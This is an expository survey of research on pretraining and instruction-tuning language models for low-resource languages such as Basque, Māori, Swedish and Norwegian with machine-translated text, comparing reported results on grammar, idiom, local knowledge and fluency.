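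The source language's grammar affects machine-translated text mostly by changing how often each form occurs. The Basque verb in *ikusi dut*, "I have seen it", already includes the "I". Adding the pronoun, as in *nik ikusi dut*, stresses that the speaker is the one who saw it. English needs the pronoun either way, so a system that stays close to the English will tend to write *nik* too often. Each sentence is grammatical, but a language model trained on millions of them learns to stress the speaker where a Basque writer would not.

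Machine-translated text also keeps the topics of its source. A Spanish web collection has plenty about Madrid and Mexico and little about Basque towns, politicians or sports clubs, and translating it into Basque doesn't change that.

### The Basque experiment of 2023

In *Not Enough Data to Pre-train Your Language Model?*, Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues (2023) measured how much these losses matter for Basque. They used BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by guessing hidden words and does not write running text. They translated from Spanish, which shares the most parallel data with Basque. Their translation system, trained on 8.6 million sentence pairs, scored 13.2 BLEU on FLORES, about the same as NLLB's 14.2 from English. Training on half the pairs gave almost the same score, 13.0.

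Two bilingual speakers checked 100 of the translated sentences and judged 71 percent to be correct translations and 91 percent to be well-formed Basque. Urbizu and colleagues argue that mistranslations may do little harm in pretraining because the model is not given the Spanish source text. That is reasonable for grammar, but about one sentence in eleven was not well-formed, and a model can also learn false statements from a well-formed mistranslation.

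To measure vocabulary, the team machine-translated the Spanish half of a Basque–Spanish parallel corpus into Basque. The corpus's Basque half had 549,000 distinct words in 29 million. The machine translation had 16 percent fewer distinct words, with 462,000 in 28 million.

The team then trained several BERT models and tested them on BasqueGLUE, a set of nine tasks such as finding names, sorting texts by topic and recognising opinions. They also measured how often each model correctly guessed a hidden word in news articles outside its training text.

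| Training text | Words | BasqueGLUE average | Hidden words guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, mixed sources | 351 million | 73.40 | 61.07% |
| Native, news and Wikipedia | 125 million | 71.98 | 58.97% |
| Translated, mixed Spanish sources | 2.17 billion | 71.40 | 49.67% |
| Translated, local Spanish-language news | 378 million | 72.21 | 53.66% |
| Native half of the parallel corpus | 29 million | 69.19 | 43.75% |
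| Spanish half, translated into Basque | 28 million | 68.65 | 41.98% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because both models trained on the same content and about the same number of words. The model trained on native text averaged only 0.5 points higher on BasqueGLUE, and Urbizu and colleagues concluded that the translated text was adequate. But the native model did better on seven of the nine tasks. The translated model's largest lead, five points, was on judging attitudes to vaccines, the task whose scores varied most from run to run. Without that task, the native model's average lead grows to 1.2 points. Some of the Basque in a parallel corpus may also have been translated from Spanish by people, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

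Translating local news worked better than translating Spanish text in general. The team collected 548 million words from Spanish-language news sources in the Basque Country, and the model trained on the translations beat one trained on nearly six times as much translated general text. Its vocabulary also included more of the names and other words in the test tasks. Part of its lead in guessing hidden words is probably because the test consists of news.

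The team also mixed native and translated text. There was far more translated text, so they repeated the native text to raise its share.

| Mix | BasqueGLUE average | Hidden words guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% native, 80% translated | 72.38 | 58.64% |
| 50% native, 50% translated | 73.12 | 59.84% |
| 80% native, 20% translated | 73.47 | 61.05% |
| Translated first, then native | 72.75 | 58.61% |
| Native only | 73.40 | 61.07% |

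Only the mix with 80 percent native text matched the native model. Its lead of 0.07 points is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment gives no real evidence that two billion translated words improved the best Basque model of the time. It also shows that translated text can harm a model when it makes up more of the mix than native text. The newer Basque corpus has about 3.5 billion tokens, so translations can add even less to it.

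### Why classification scores miss the damage

A BasqueGLUE score is weak evidence of how well a model writes Basque. A model can classify a headline as being about football, or a comment as hostile, by recognising a few telling words, without working out which of a noun's many endings fits the sentence or whether a speaker would phrase it that way. Each model was also trained on labelled Basque examples before the test, which can make up for some weaknesses from pretraining.

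The model trained on general translated text was only 2.0 points behind the best native model on BasqueGLUE, but 11.4 points behind in predicting hidden words, which is closer to writing. Even the model trained on 125 million native words, a seventeenth as many words as the translated-text model had, predicted hidden words far better.

Most of the 11.4-point gap is probably due to the subject matter and style of the Spanish collection, since translation accounted for only 1.8 points in the matched comparison, where the topics were the same. The models also split text into tokens differently, so their guessing scores are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer who translates a general English or Spanish web collection gets the foreign subject matter along with the translation errors.

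### Translations from 24 languages

In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) tested writing-related skills more directly by reversing the usual direction of translation. Kunz trained small English models of 125 million weights on web text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated into English from 24 languages, ranging from Swedish and Czech to Zulu and Northern Sámi, with native English web text as the baseline. The training sets were 100 megabytes and 1 gigabyte, though five of the languages had too little text for the larger size.

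One measure was perplexity on native English, which is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where wᵢ is the token at position i and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The other measure was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a single error. A model gets a pair right if it finds the grammatical sentence more probable, so guessing scores 50 percent.

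| Training text | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, Wikibooks | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, 100 MB | 29.1 | 19.1 | 67.1% |
| Translated, 100 MB (24 languages) | 38.2 to 79.4 | 20.1 to 28.2 | 63.3 to 67.7% |
| Native, 1 GB | 15.3 | 12.7 | 75.4% |
| Translated, 1 GB (19 languages) | 21.0 to 26.0 | 14.2 to 16.1 | 69.0 to 74.4% |

No model trained on translated text matched the native English model on perplexity. The web test exaggerates the gap, because its text comes from the same collection as the native model's training text, but the gap also appears on Wikibooks. On grammar, the translated and native models did about equally well at 100 megabytes, but at 1 gigabyte every translated model scored between one and seven points lower. (Elsewhere the paper gives the native grammar scores as 66.2 and 76.0 percent, which doesn't change this pattern.) A small experiment can therefore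 miss a loss in grammar that appears only with more training text.

In the same table, every model trained on 1 gigabyte of translations beat the model trained on 100 megabytes of native text on both perplexity and grammar. When a language has too little native text, training on ten times as much translated text would therefore be the better choice, provided the translations were as good as these.

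Perplexity was strongly correlated with translation quality. Kunz scored Gemma's translations from each language into English on the BOUQuET test. For the 1-gigabyte models, the correlation between Gemma's chrF and perplexity on FLORES+ was −0.86, so the better Gemma translated a language, the better the resulting model tended to predict English. Translation quality had almost no relation to the grammar scores, which instead correlated with how closely the source language's sentence structure resembles that of English (0.61). Swedish gave the best grammar score and Javanese the worst, though Tamil, which is very unlike English, was second best. The correlations cover fewer than 20 languages, whose web texts also differ in topic and quality, so they don't prove that sentence structure caused the differences in grammar scores.

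If the pattern holds, a better translation system would improve a model's general command of a language more than it would improve the model's grammar. Choosing a structurally similar source language would help the grammar, but that is hard for Basque. The large languages most similar to it in structure, probably ones such as Turkish or Japanese, have few sentence pairs with Basque, while Spanish has more pairs but a very different grammar.

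Translations from different languages also differed from one another. A model trained on translations from one language was somewhat better at predicting translations from a structurally similar language, though the correlation was weak (about −0.25). Kunz calls these varieties "dialects" of translationese and suggests that mixing several source languages might make the text more varied. All the translated corpora were less varied than native English, with between 351,000 and 611,000 distinct words in 100 megabytes, compared with 836,000 in native text. Differences in topic explain some of this gap because, unlike in the Basque experiment, the texts were not the same.

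Kunz describes the results as close to an upper bound on the quality of translated training text. Translation systems write English better than they write any small language, so machine-translated Māori would contain more errors than machine-translated English, and a model trained on it would probably lose more performance. Translated corpora also keep the content of their source documents, so a Māori model trained on translated English would learn few Māori names, idioms or customs, a problem the tests do not measure. The tested models are very small, however, and larger ones may cope better with translationese or learn it more thoroughly.

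### Repairing the damage with native text

Two other studies tried to get the benefits of translated text while limiting the damage. Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, translated English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati. They trained a tiny language model, with 28 million weights, on native text only, then used its perplexity on each translated document to filter out poor ones. This approach needs a modest amount of clean native text but no quality-estimation model that covers the language. Its drawback is that perplexity can be high either because a text is bad or because it is original.

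The main models the team trained next were also small, with 85 million weights for Hindi and 28 million for Gujarati. The first two columns of scores are averages over understanding tasks, such as classifying news, and the other two are over writing tasks, such as composing headlines.

| Training text | Hindi, understanding | Gujarati, understanding | Hindi, writing | Gujarati, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
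| Native | 77.60 | 79.95 | 32.04 | 15.54 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.26 | 77.65 | 31.14 | 14.39 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.63 | 79.55 | 31.13 | 15.33 |
| Translated, filtered, plus 10% native | 77.52 | 80.23 | not tested | not tested |

Filtering recovered most of the loss in understanding, and adding a small amount of native text recovered nearly all the rest. For writing, filtering helped Gujarati but not Hindi. The writing scores also count words shared with a reference text, as BLEU does, so they don't show whether a Hindi speaker would find the headlines natural. The final version of the paper, *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024), reports that translated text was also competitive with native text when used to continue pretraining two larger models, Gemma with 2 billion weights and Llama with 8 billion.

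A control experiment by the same team agrees with Kunz on grammar. They trained English models on text translated from Hindi and tested them on nine tasks. One of these, CoLA, asks a model to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and the score is a correlation with expert judgements, multiplied by 100. The model trained on filtered translations scored 34.0 and the native model 40.3. On recognising whether a film review is positive, the scores were 88.3 and 90.9. The translated model lost a sixth of its grammar score and about 3 percent of its sentiment score. English text translated from Gujarati gave much worse results on most tasks than text from Hindi, probably because the translation system handled Gujarati less well. (The team's other suggestion is that Hindi web pages contain a lot of English words.)

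Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained models on English text machine-translated into Indonesian and Tamil, then continued pretraining on a smaller amount of native text. The table shows results for their largest models, which have 774 million weights. The grammar test uses sentence pairs like BLiMP's, and the Indonesian toxicity test measures how well a model recognises abusive language.

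| Training text | Grammar, Indonesian | Grammar, Tamil | Sentiment, Indonesian | Toxicity, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native only | 57.4 | 70.9 | 63.7 | 54.7 |
| Translated only | 49.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 45.2 |
| Translated, then native | 54.5 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 48.3 |

The native-only models had 4.3 billion tokens of Indonesian and 5 billion of Tamil, while the models in the last row had only 1 billion and 2.5 billion native tokens. In Tamil, combining translated and native text worked better than training on twice as much native text, both on this grammar test and at predicting native text. This is the strongest result in favour of translated pretraining, even though the Tamil translations were poor, with a BLEU score of 4.6 on an earlier version of FLORES.

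The Indonesian results are less encouraging. The model trained only on translations did no better than chance on grammar, although the translation system was good (BLEU 38.7). It scored only a point below the native model on sentiment, so the sentiment test alone would not have revealed its weaknesses. It was 9.5 points behind in recognising abuse, and training it on a billion native tokens closed only a third of that gap. What counts as an insult depends on the society, and the translated web pages described a different one. All the models also learned their tasks from machine-translated examples, which may have favoured those trained on translations.

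Velasco and Roque also had a language model rewrite the English in simpler words before translation, expecting simple sentences to be easier to translate correctly. The rewriting cut the number of distinct English words by a quarter, and models trained on the translations were worse at predicting native text at every size. Variety in the text seems to matter more than ease of translation.

### Larger models

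Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on their translations and the original English text. They then compared its accuracy with that of other small models on mostly multiple-choice questions in ten languages.

| Language | Wang and colleagues' model | Gemma (2.6 billion weights) | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 46.1% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| Indonesian | 47.5% | 48.3% | 49.4% |
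| Swahili | 44.4% | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| Welsh | 38.7% | 32.3% | 37.1% |

The translations helped most in Swahili and Welsh, which have the least native text, even though the model was trained on a tenth or less of the text that some of its rivals had used. But the models it was compared with were trained on little Swahili or Welsh, so the result shows that translated text is much better than almost none. Many of the tests were also first written in English, which favours a model trained on translated English web pages, and none of the tests requires the model to write Welsh.

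Large languages like German already have plentiful native text, so the question is whether translations can add anything. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated a carefully selected English collection into 725 billion tokens of German, reasoning that German lacks careful selection as well as quantity. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights on 12 billion tokens each. The model trained on translations averaged 38.7 percent on four German tests, and models trained on two native German collections averaged 36.8 and 38.3. Filtering the translations raised the score to 40.2. With a standard error of about 1.4 points and one training run for each model, only the largest of these differences, between 40.2 and 36.8, gives much evidence of a real effect. The models trained on native text did as well or better on the test of general knowledge, and those trained on translations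 did best on common-sense and school science questions.

The team also continued pretraining an English model with 7 billion weights, replacing part of the English text with translated German. When translated German made up 20 percent of the text, the German average rose from 45.4 to 49.9 percent, and the English average stayed about the same. The comparison model had no German in this stage, so the gain shows only that some German helps. Native German might have helped as much or more. Kraus and colleagues say that their collection does not replace native German text and is not evidence that translations represent German culture.

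*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data* (Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues, 2026) compares translation with other ways to make up for a shortage of native text, using Japanese. Kiyomaru and colleagues trained each model on 9 billion tokens of native Japanese and 63 billion tokens of one other kind of text: the same native text repeated, English, English translated into Japanese, native Japanese paraphrased by a language model, or native documents with machine-written questions and answers. They also trained models on 63 billion more tokens of native text for comparison. The paraphrases and the question-and-answer text matched or beat the extra native text, but Kiyomaru and colleagues do not claim this for the translations. Where a language model already writes the language well, reworking native text is therefore probably a better way to produce training text than translating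 English, and it keeps local subject matter. This would be more realistic for Basque than for most small languages, which lack such a model.

### When a model only has to find things

Noisy translations do the least harm in models that don't generate text. In *Less is More*, Navasardyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues (2026) adapted a search model for Armenian. The model uses an encoder to rank documents by their similarity to a query. They trained it on titles and texts of Reddit posts, which they translated into Armenian with an open model.

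The translations were bad, with verbs that did not agree with their subjects and idioms translated word for word. Correcting 100 sample pairs took roughly 70 edits for every 100 words. Yet training on 10,000 such pairs raised the search model's average score on four Armenian tests from 64.3 to 76.1. On 185 queries and documents that people had written in Armenian, the score rose from 58 to 79. Training on a million pairs gave a slightly lower average than training on 10,000, 73.9, but when the team averaged the new weights with the original ones, the million pairs did better, scoring 79.0 against 76.4. Much better translations gave the same average score of 76.1. A similar test in Georgian also showed a clear gain from 10,000 pairs.

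The model has to learn only that a title and its text match, and they still match when the grammar of both is broken. It had also already been trained on many languages, so it mostly needed to connect Armenian words to what it had learned from those languages. The result is not evidence that a model could learn to write Armenian from the same text.

### A cheap remedy or a flatter language

Training on translated text appears to help some of a model's abilities and harm others. Supporters cite better scores on understanding and knowledge, critics cite problems with vocabulary, grammar and local knowledge, and both are largely right. In *How Can Synthetic Data Improve Multilingual Language Model Pretraining?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that training on knowledge-rich English text translated into low-resource languages gave their models more world knowledge but made them less fluent.

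The usefulness of machine-translated text probably depends most on how much native text exists. Where there is almost none, translations help a lot even if they are poor, as in Tamil and Welsh. Where there is enough, they add little, as in the Basque mix with 80 percent native text. In both cases, the native text should carry as much weight as possible, either by repeating it or by training on it last. The evidence on which method is better is mixed. Repetition did slightly better for Basque, but Velasco and Roque tested only training on native text last.

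Māori falls between these cases. It has more text than most small languages, but less than the models in these experiments used, and none of the experiments includes it. Systems that translate into Māori are also weaker than those that translate into English or German, and Kunz's results suggest that this would increase the harm from training on translated text. A developer would do well to translate material about New Zealand before general English web pages, as Urbizu and colleagues did with Basque news.

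Zhu and colleagues also used translations to select native training text. With translated high-quality English as examples of good content, they trained a classifier to find similar documents among noisy native web pages. The filter did as well as rules hand-written by experts, and better on tests of knowledge when both discarded the same share of pages. Stricter filtering improved results even though it left less text. This method keeps translations out of the model's training text, although the classifier may favour pages that resemble English ones.

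Whichever method a developer uses, sentence pairs like those in BLiMP would be a better test than the average score on a set of classification tasks, and they take little work to write. For Māori, a few hundred pairs that differ only in *a* and *o*, or in a single particle, would show whether adding translated text had made a model worse at grammar that English lacks.

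## Chat assistants trained on translated instructions

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may respond to a question with another question, because exam papers and quiz pages list one question after another. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on requests paired with answers, just as translation systems train on source sentences paired with translations. Because the model learns to write the answers, it picks up any clumsy wording in them, while clumsy wording in the requests does little harm.

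Text in Basque or Māori builds up because people write news, laws and theses for each other. Hardly anyone writes down a request together with a good answer to it, so such data exists only where somebody has paid for it or generated it. In English, people wrote the 9,500 requests and answers in the No Robots dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the roughly 518,000 in SlimOrca. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* that smaller languages lack both datasets written by native speakers and assistants fluent enough to generate them.

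### Ways to get instructions

The methods differ mainly in who or what writes the answers.

| Method | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translate an English set | machine-translated | machine-translated |
| Translate only at the last step | English | machine-translated |
| Write requests to fit existing texts | machine-made | native text |
| Generate from local texts | AI-written in the language | AI-written in the language |
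| Use no ready-made answers in the language | machine-translated | the model's own attempts, scored by another model |

Translating a set of English instructions is the most common method, and it at least gets the model to start following requests. *Making Instruction Finetuning Accessible to Non-English Languages* (2023) reports that translated instructions clearly improved Swedish models on tasks they had not trained on, and kept them competitive with models ten times their size.

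Much of the text in an English instruction set has already passed through a language model before a translation system adds its own errors. In *XL-Instruct*, Iyer, Rei and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage by leaving translation until late in the process. A large model takes a passage of English web text and writes a request that the passage would answer. It then rewrites the pair so that the request makes sense alone and the answer is accurate, natural and informative. Three translation models translate each sentence of the answer, and a quality-estimation model picks the best version. The team then discards the worst-scoring fifth of the answers, which leaves about 32,000 pairs. The request stays in English, with an added instruction to reply in the target language, such as Irish.

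Before this training, the best of seven open models for Irish won only 13 percent of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the best for Maltese won 10 percent. The best for Portuguese won 63 percent. Training on 8,000 of the new pairs raised the win rate from 7.4 to 21.5 percent. But GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the result is not evidence that an Irish speaker would find the answers natural. The method also translates the answers the model learns to write, so it depends heavily on quality estimation, which is risky for Māori because the estimators are weakest there.

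The reverse arrangement resembles back-translation. Iyer and colleagues describe an earlier method, MURI, which translates a native document into English, has a model write a request that the document would answer, and translates only the request back. The answer is still text that a person wrote. But a news article or thesis chapter seldom reads like a helpful reply, so the model may learn good language and an odd way of answering.

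### A Basque pipeline built on translations

In 2024 Basque had no instruction data. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) followed the usual order of work. They first continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 521 million words of clean Basque, adding English as a fifth of the mix so that the model would not lose its English. Then they tuned it on No Robots or SlimOrca, translated into Basque by the local service Elia. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation on about 61,000 translated examples, each with a better and a worse answer.

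The team translated 100 requests into Basque by hand, and a native speaker graded the replies. "Llama chat" in the table is Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat, unchanged | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Llama without extra Basque, translated SlimOrca | 14 | 34 | 52 |
| Llama with extra Basque, translated No Robots | 15 | 33 | 52 |
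| Llama with extra Basque, translated SlimOrca | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| The same, plus translated preferences | 30 | 37 | 33 |

The pipeline made a clear difference, though Llama chat answered 91 of the same 100 requests correctly in English. With one grader and 100 requests, the gain from 23 to 30 could be due to chance. Applying the translated preferences directly to Llama chat made it slightly worse, with 2 correct replies instead of 6.

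The grades also measure only whether a reply did what the request asked. A correct answer in stiff, English-sounding Basque counted as correct, so this experiment could not detect the harm translated answers are most likely to do. The requests were also translated from an English set, and models trained on translations tend to get inflated scores on translated tests.

### The Latxa study

Sainz and colleagues questioned the order of the training steps. They started with three versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama: the plain pretrained model, the same model after continued pretraining on Basque (called Latxa), and Llama chat. Each version could be trained further on any combination of native Basque text, English instructions and Basque instructions, or on none of them, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 combinations. They left out six that would have repeated training a model had already received. The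 remaining 18 included Llama chat unchanged.

Llama chat generated both the requests and the answers in English. The team avoided ready-made instruction datasets because many contain the output of stronger models, which could have made a weak training method look good. The team then used Latxa to translate the pairs into Basque, because conventional translation systems often fail on requests that mix prose and computer code.

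For the human evaluation, the team opened a public arena for 14 days. Participants typed a request, read answers from two models and chose the better one or called it a tie. About 1,680 people took part and gave 12,890 preferences. Most had a degree and spoke Basque natively or very well. Prizes for activity attracted some people who clicked through answers just to raise their totals, and the team found and banned them.

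Participants judged content and language in separate questions. In Basque, one model may give the right facts in broken sentences while another writes well but gets the facts wrong, and a single vote wouldn't show whether content or language decided the choice. Public arenas for English don't need separate questions, since nearly every model writes fluent English. Participants whose two answers conflicted answered a third question about which reply was better overall.

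The team turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual arena scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of comparisons, and one with a 300-point lead wins about 85 percent. The arena scores below have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 points, slightly more in a few cases. The local knowledge column gives accuracy on questions about the Basque Country.

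| Model | Basque tests, average | Local knowledge | Arena: content | Arena: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat, 8 billion | 50.8 | 45.0 | 766 | 783 |
| + Basque text and English instructions | 62.3 | 65.2 | 1031 | 1036 |
| + Basque text and translated instructions | 61.5 | 66.1 | 1045 | 1034 |
| + Basque text and both | 62.4 | 65.6 | 1047 | 1038 |
| Llama chat, 70 billion | 68.1 | 53.5 | not tested | not tested |
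| + Basque text and English instructions | 77.5 | 77.7 | 1127 | 1083 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5 | 80.5 | 1150 | 1082 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.8 | 1183 | 1093 |

Native Basque text had the largest effect, raising accuracy by up to 12 points and arena scores by over 300 points. The gains were largest in models trained without Basque instructions. Latxa, which had already been trained on that text, gained little from training on it again.

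Training on instructions also helped. Among models that started from Llama chat and trained on Basque text, those that also trained on instructions scored nearly 100 arena points higher than those that did not, though the gain barely showed on the multiple-choice tests. The instructions apparently helped the models keep behaving as assistants while they learned Basque. The language of the instructions made little difference. English instructions did slightly better than translated ones overall, and using both was the most reliable choice, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Quadrupling the number of instructions didn't help.

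So translated instructions seem almost unnecessary when a developer has a few billion tokens of native text. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained only on Basque text and English instructions, yet speakers rated its language as highly as that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It trailed them mainly on content. Both commercial models are now about two years old, so the comparison doesn't show how the Basque model would fare against current ones.

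The study also reversed the usual order by adding Basque to a model already trained to chat. Models that started from Llama chat beat those that started from the plain model, both on the tests and in the arena. Continuing the pretraining on Basque first, as Corral and colleagues had done, gave no measurable advantage over training on Basque and instructions together. However, the models built on Llama chat lost some of their English and Spanish, which did not happen with those built on the plain version.

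Starting from Llama chat also carried over much of Meta's safety training. A model built on plain Llama gave unsafe replies to 44 percent of dangerous requests in Basque, compared with 24 percent for one built on Llama chat. Llama chat itself gave unsafe replies to only 8 percent, but mostly because it misunderstood the Basque. The test probably used only about 25 requests, since all the rates are multiples of 4 percent.

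Sainz and colleagues had no instructions written by Basque speakers, so they could not measure how much better those would have been. Their study covers one language and one family of models. They found that tests first written in Basque matched Basque speakers' preferences more closely than translated tests.

### The Waikato trials in Māori

The University of Waikato's attempts to build a Māori assistant went much worse. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes several, all using hardware a university department can afford. The researchers ran roughly the first 30 percent of Alpaca, an English instruction set, through Google Translate, although a native speaker had judged such translations poor. They added English–Māori translation pairs and machine-translated opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles about tribes and deities. For some models, they also made artificial pairs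 from theses written in Māori, using one sentence as the request and the next as the answer.

The researchers tuned Llama 2 on this mixture. Asked in Māori about the benefits of school, it began a plausible sentence and then repeated *momo* ("kind") until the output ended. The same sentence spelled long vowels inconsistently, doubling the vowel in *waahanga* but leaving it unmarked in *nga*. Asked about the Treaty of Waitangi, the model gave the correct year, 1840, but named the parties as the governments of *Inia* and *Ahia* (India and Asia) instead of the British Crown and Māori chiefs.

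InternLM2, a Chinese model with 7 billion weights, translated the Māori questions into English instead of answering them. Given a question about when the sun comes up, Google's Gemma, with 2 billion weights, produced another question, about whether people in Hamilton can see kiwi with the naked eye.

The trials cannot separate the effect of the translated instructions from several other causes of the poor results. The models were small and old even by the standards of 2024, and they had been trained on little Māori. The instruction set was small, and the researchers did not train a model on instructions written by Māori speakers for comparison. They also found conflicting advice about the data format that Llama 2 required. Some of the training data was bound to teach the wrong behaviour, because a model trained on consecutive thesis sentences learns to reply with whatever might come next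 in a thesis, and one trained on many translation pairs learns to translate.

Two of the other outputs suggest that translated data was not the only problem. Mistral 7B, tuned only on the English Alpaca, invented a New Zealand shopping site called Parani. Llama 3, with no extra training, answered one question by repeating the invented word *kākāhē* dozens of times. The Basque projects also differed in that their models had trained on more than a billion tokens of native text, which seems to be the step that matters most.

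The researchers suspected poor or scarce data and stopped tuning. They turned to retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so bad training data cannot damage its existing ability in the language. Software splits a document into chunks, finds the ones most similar to the question, and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them.

Results with two Māori documents, on sailing double-hulled canoes and on Māori students, were mostly poor as well. Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma often produced a version of "I don't know" or repeated the question. Only NeMo, a 12-billion-weight model from Mistral and Nvidia, gave reasonable answers. The search step may have caused the poor results, because its encoder's vocabulary does not seem to cover Māori. Several models also wrote umlauts instead of macrons, probably because the text extracted from the PDF contained the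 same error.

As a by-product of the trials, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the translated instructions from Māori written by people, and it was right about 98 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from subject matter, since few Māori authors write about algorithms, a typical Alpaca topic. The classifier also tended to label any short sentence as machine-translated.

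### Losing the natural phrase

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Swedish. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) tests whether models prefer natural Swedish to Swedish that is merely correct. The tests use sentence pairs like BLiMP's, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

One set of pairs covers 479 idioms. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, and the wrong version has apples and oranges, as in English. Another set comes from a popular book about English influence on Swedish and contrasts literal translations with phrasing that the book's author recommends. "I enjoy drawing" translated word for word is *Jag njuter av att rita*, but a Swede would more likely say *Jag tycker om att rita*. Kunz kept only pairs of equal length in which the natural version was clearly better, 98 for the small model and 134 for the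 large one.

The small model has 135 million weights and was pretrained further on 25 billion tokens of Swedish. Gemma translated its 456,780 training conversations from English, with instructions to make them as idiomatic as possible. The large model is an 8-billion-weight version of Llama that the organisation AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text, then tuned on a set translated by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right before and after tuning.

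| Test | Small, before | Small, after | Large, before | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or missing words | 95.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Learners' errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation | 92.7 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| Learners' errors in word choice | 85.6 | 80.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Idioms | 81.8 | 68.4 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Harder idioms with no English or German equivalent | 77.0 | 59.0 | 92.0 | 84.0 |
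| Natural phrasing or literal translation | 69.4 | 50.0 | 82.1 | 59.7 |

After tuning on translated instructions, both models kept almost all of their grammatical ability, but their preference for natural phrasing fell by about 20 points, which left the small model at about chance. Most of the loss came early in the tuning, so using less translated data may not prevent it. During pretraining, by contrast, the large model had learned this preference more slowly than any other skill tested.

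Translation may not be the only reason the models avoid idioms. Kunz suspects that the formal, technical tone of instruction sets also contributes, since idioms are more common in speech. There was no model tuned on instructions written by Swedes for comparison, so the contribution of each factor is unclear. A spot check of 20 translated conversations had found little obvious translationese, so anyone who approves a translated set after reading a sample could miss the problem. A follow-up, *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), reports that smaller Swedish and multilingual models often favour translationese in general.

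The Basque arena showed no such loss. Models trained on translated instructions scored 1034 for language, and those trained on English instructions scored 1036. Perhaps people comparing two whole answers don't notice slightly foreign phrasing. Training the Basque models on native text and instructions at the same time may also have prevented the loss. Kunz proposes a similar remedy, mixing native text into the tuning, but did not test it.

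Samuel and colleagues avoided translated answers altogether, in Norwegian. They started from a model already pretrained on Norwegian and tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, so that it learned the form of a chat. Then they used reinforcement learning:

1. The model receives a machine-translated request and writes eight answers in Norwegian.
2. Another model, acting as judge, scores each answer, with an English reference answer to consult.
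3. Training makes the answers that scored above the average for that request more probable, and the others less probable.

Each answer's weight in training is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the judge's score and the mean and standard deviation cover the eight answers. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point. All the Norwegian answers it trains on are its own, so it never has to imitate a translation. The judge need not write good Norwegian either, as long as it understands the language well enough to recognise a better answer.

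For comparison, the team tuned the same starting model on the same request set in the ordinary way, using machine-translated answers. Five native speakers compared the outputs for fluency and preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 67.5 percent of pairs. According to the paper, even small amounts of translated answers did harm. This comparison is better evidence than the Swedish tests that translated answers cause part of the damage, because both models began from the same weights and native speakers did the judging. But the two models were trained by different methods, and reinforcement learning may preserve fluency for reasons unrelated to translation.

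The method could probably work for Basque, which has Latxa as a starting model. Māori has no such model, and the method cannot supply fluency that pretraining did not provide.

### Imported subjects

Even a flawless translation of an English instruction set would be about the English-speaking world. Its examples might cover American tax forms or Thanksgiving dinners, but they would rarely mention a *marae* (a Māori community's meeting ground) or a Basque town's festival. Chen and colleagues' results for Russian and Chinese suggested that missing local knowledge does more harm than translation errors.

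In the Latxa study, models gained local knowledge mainly from native Basque text. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model did better on average than any of the small models in the study's table, but it answered only 53.5 percent of questions about the Basque Country correctly. Small models trained on Basque text, with or without translated instructions, answered about 65 percent correctly.

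A developer can also build the instructions from local texts. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Soro* for Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic script. They describe data collection as the main bottleneck and say question-and-answer pairs are especially scarce. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 40,000 examples in Tajik from passages of Tajik school textbooks, Wikipedia, vocabulary references and material on Tajikistan's history. Native speakers reviewed several hundred for factual accuracy, naturalness and traces of other languages, and corrected or removed the bad ones. The team reports few defects but gives no figure.

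The resulting assistant beat Gemma 3, the model it came from, on the team's Tajik tests, and a trial is under way in 100 schools. The team did not train a version on translated instructions, so the benefit of local material is unmeasured. The pretraining text also brings in English subjects, because it includes English educational pages that Gemini translated into Tajik. The approach needs a model that already writes the language well, since Soro learns its style of answering from Gemini's Tajik.

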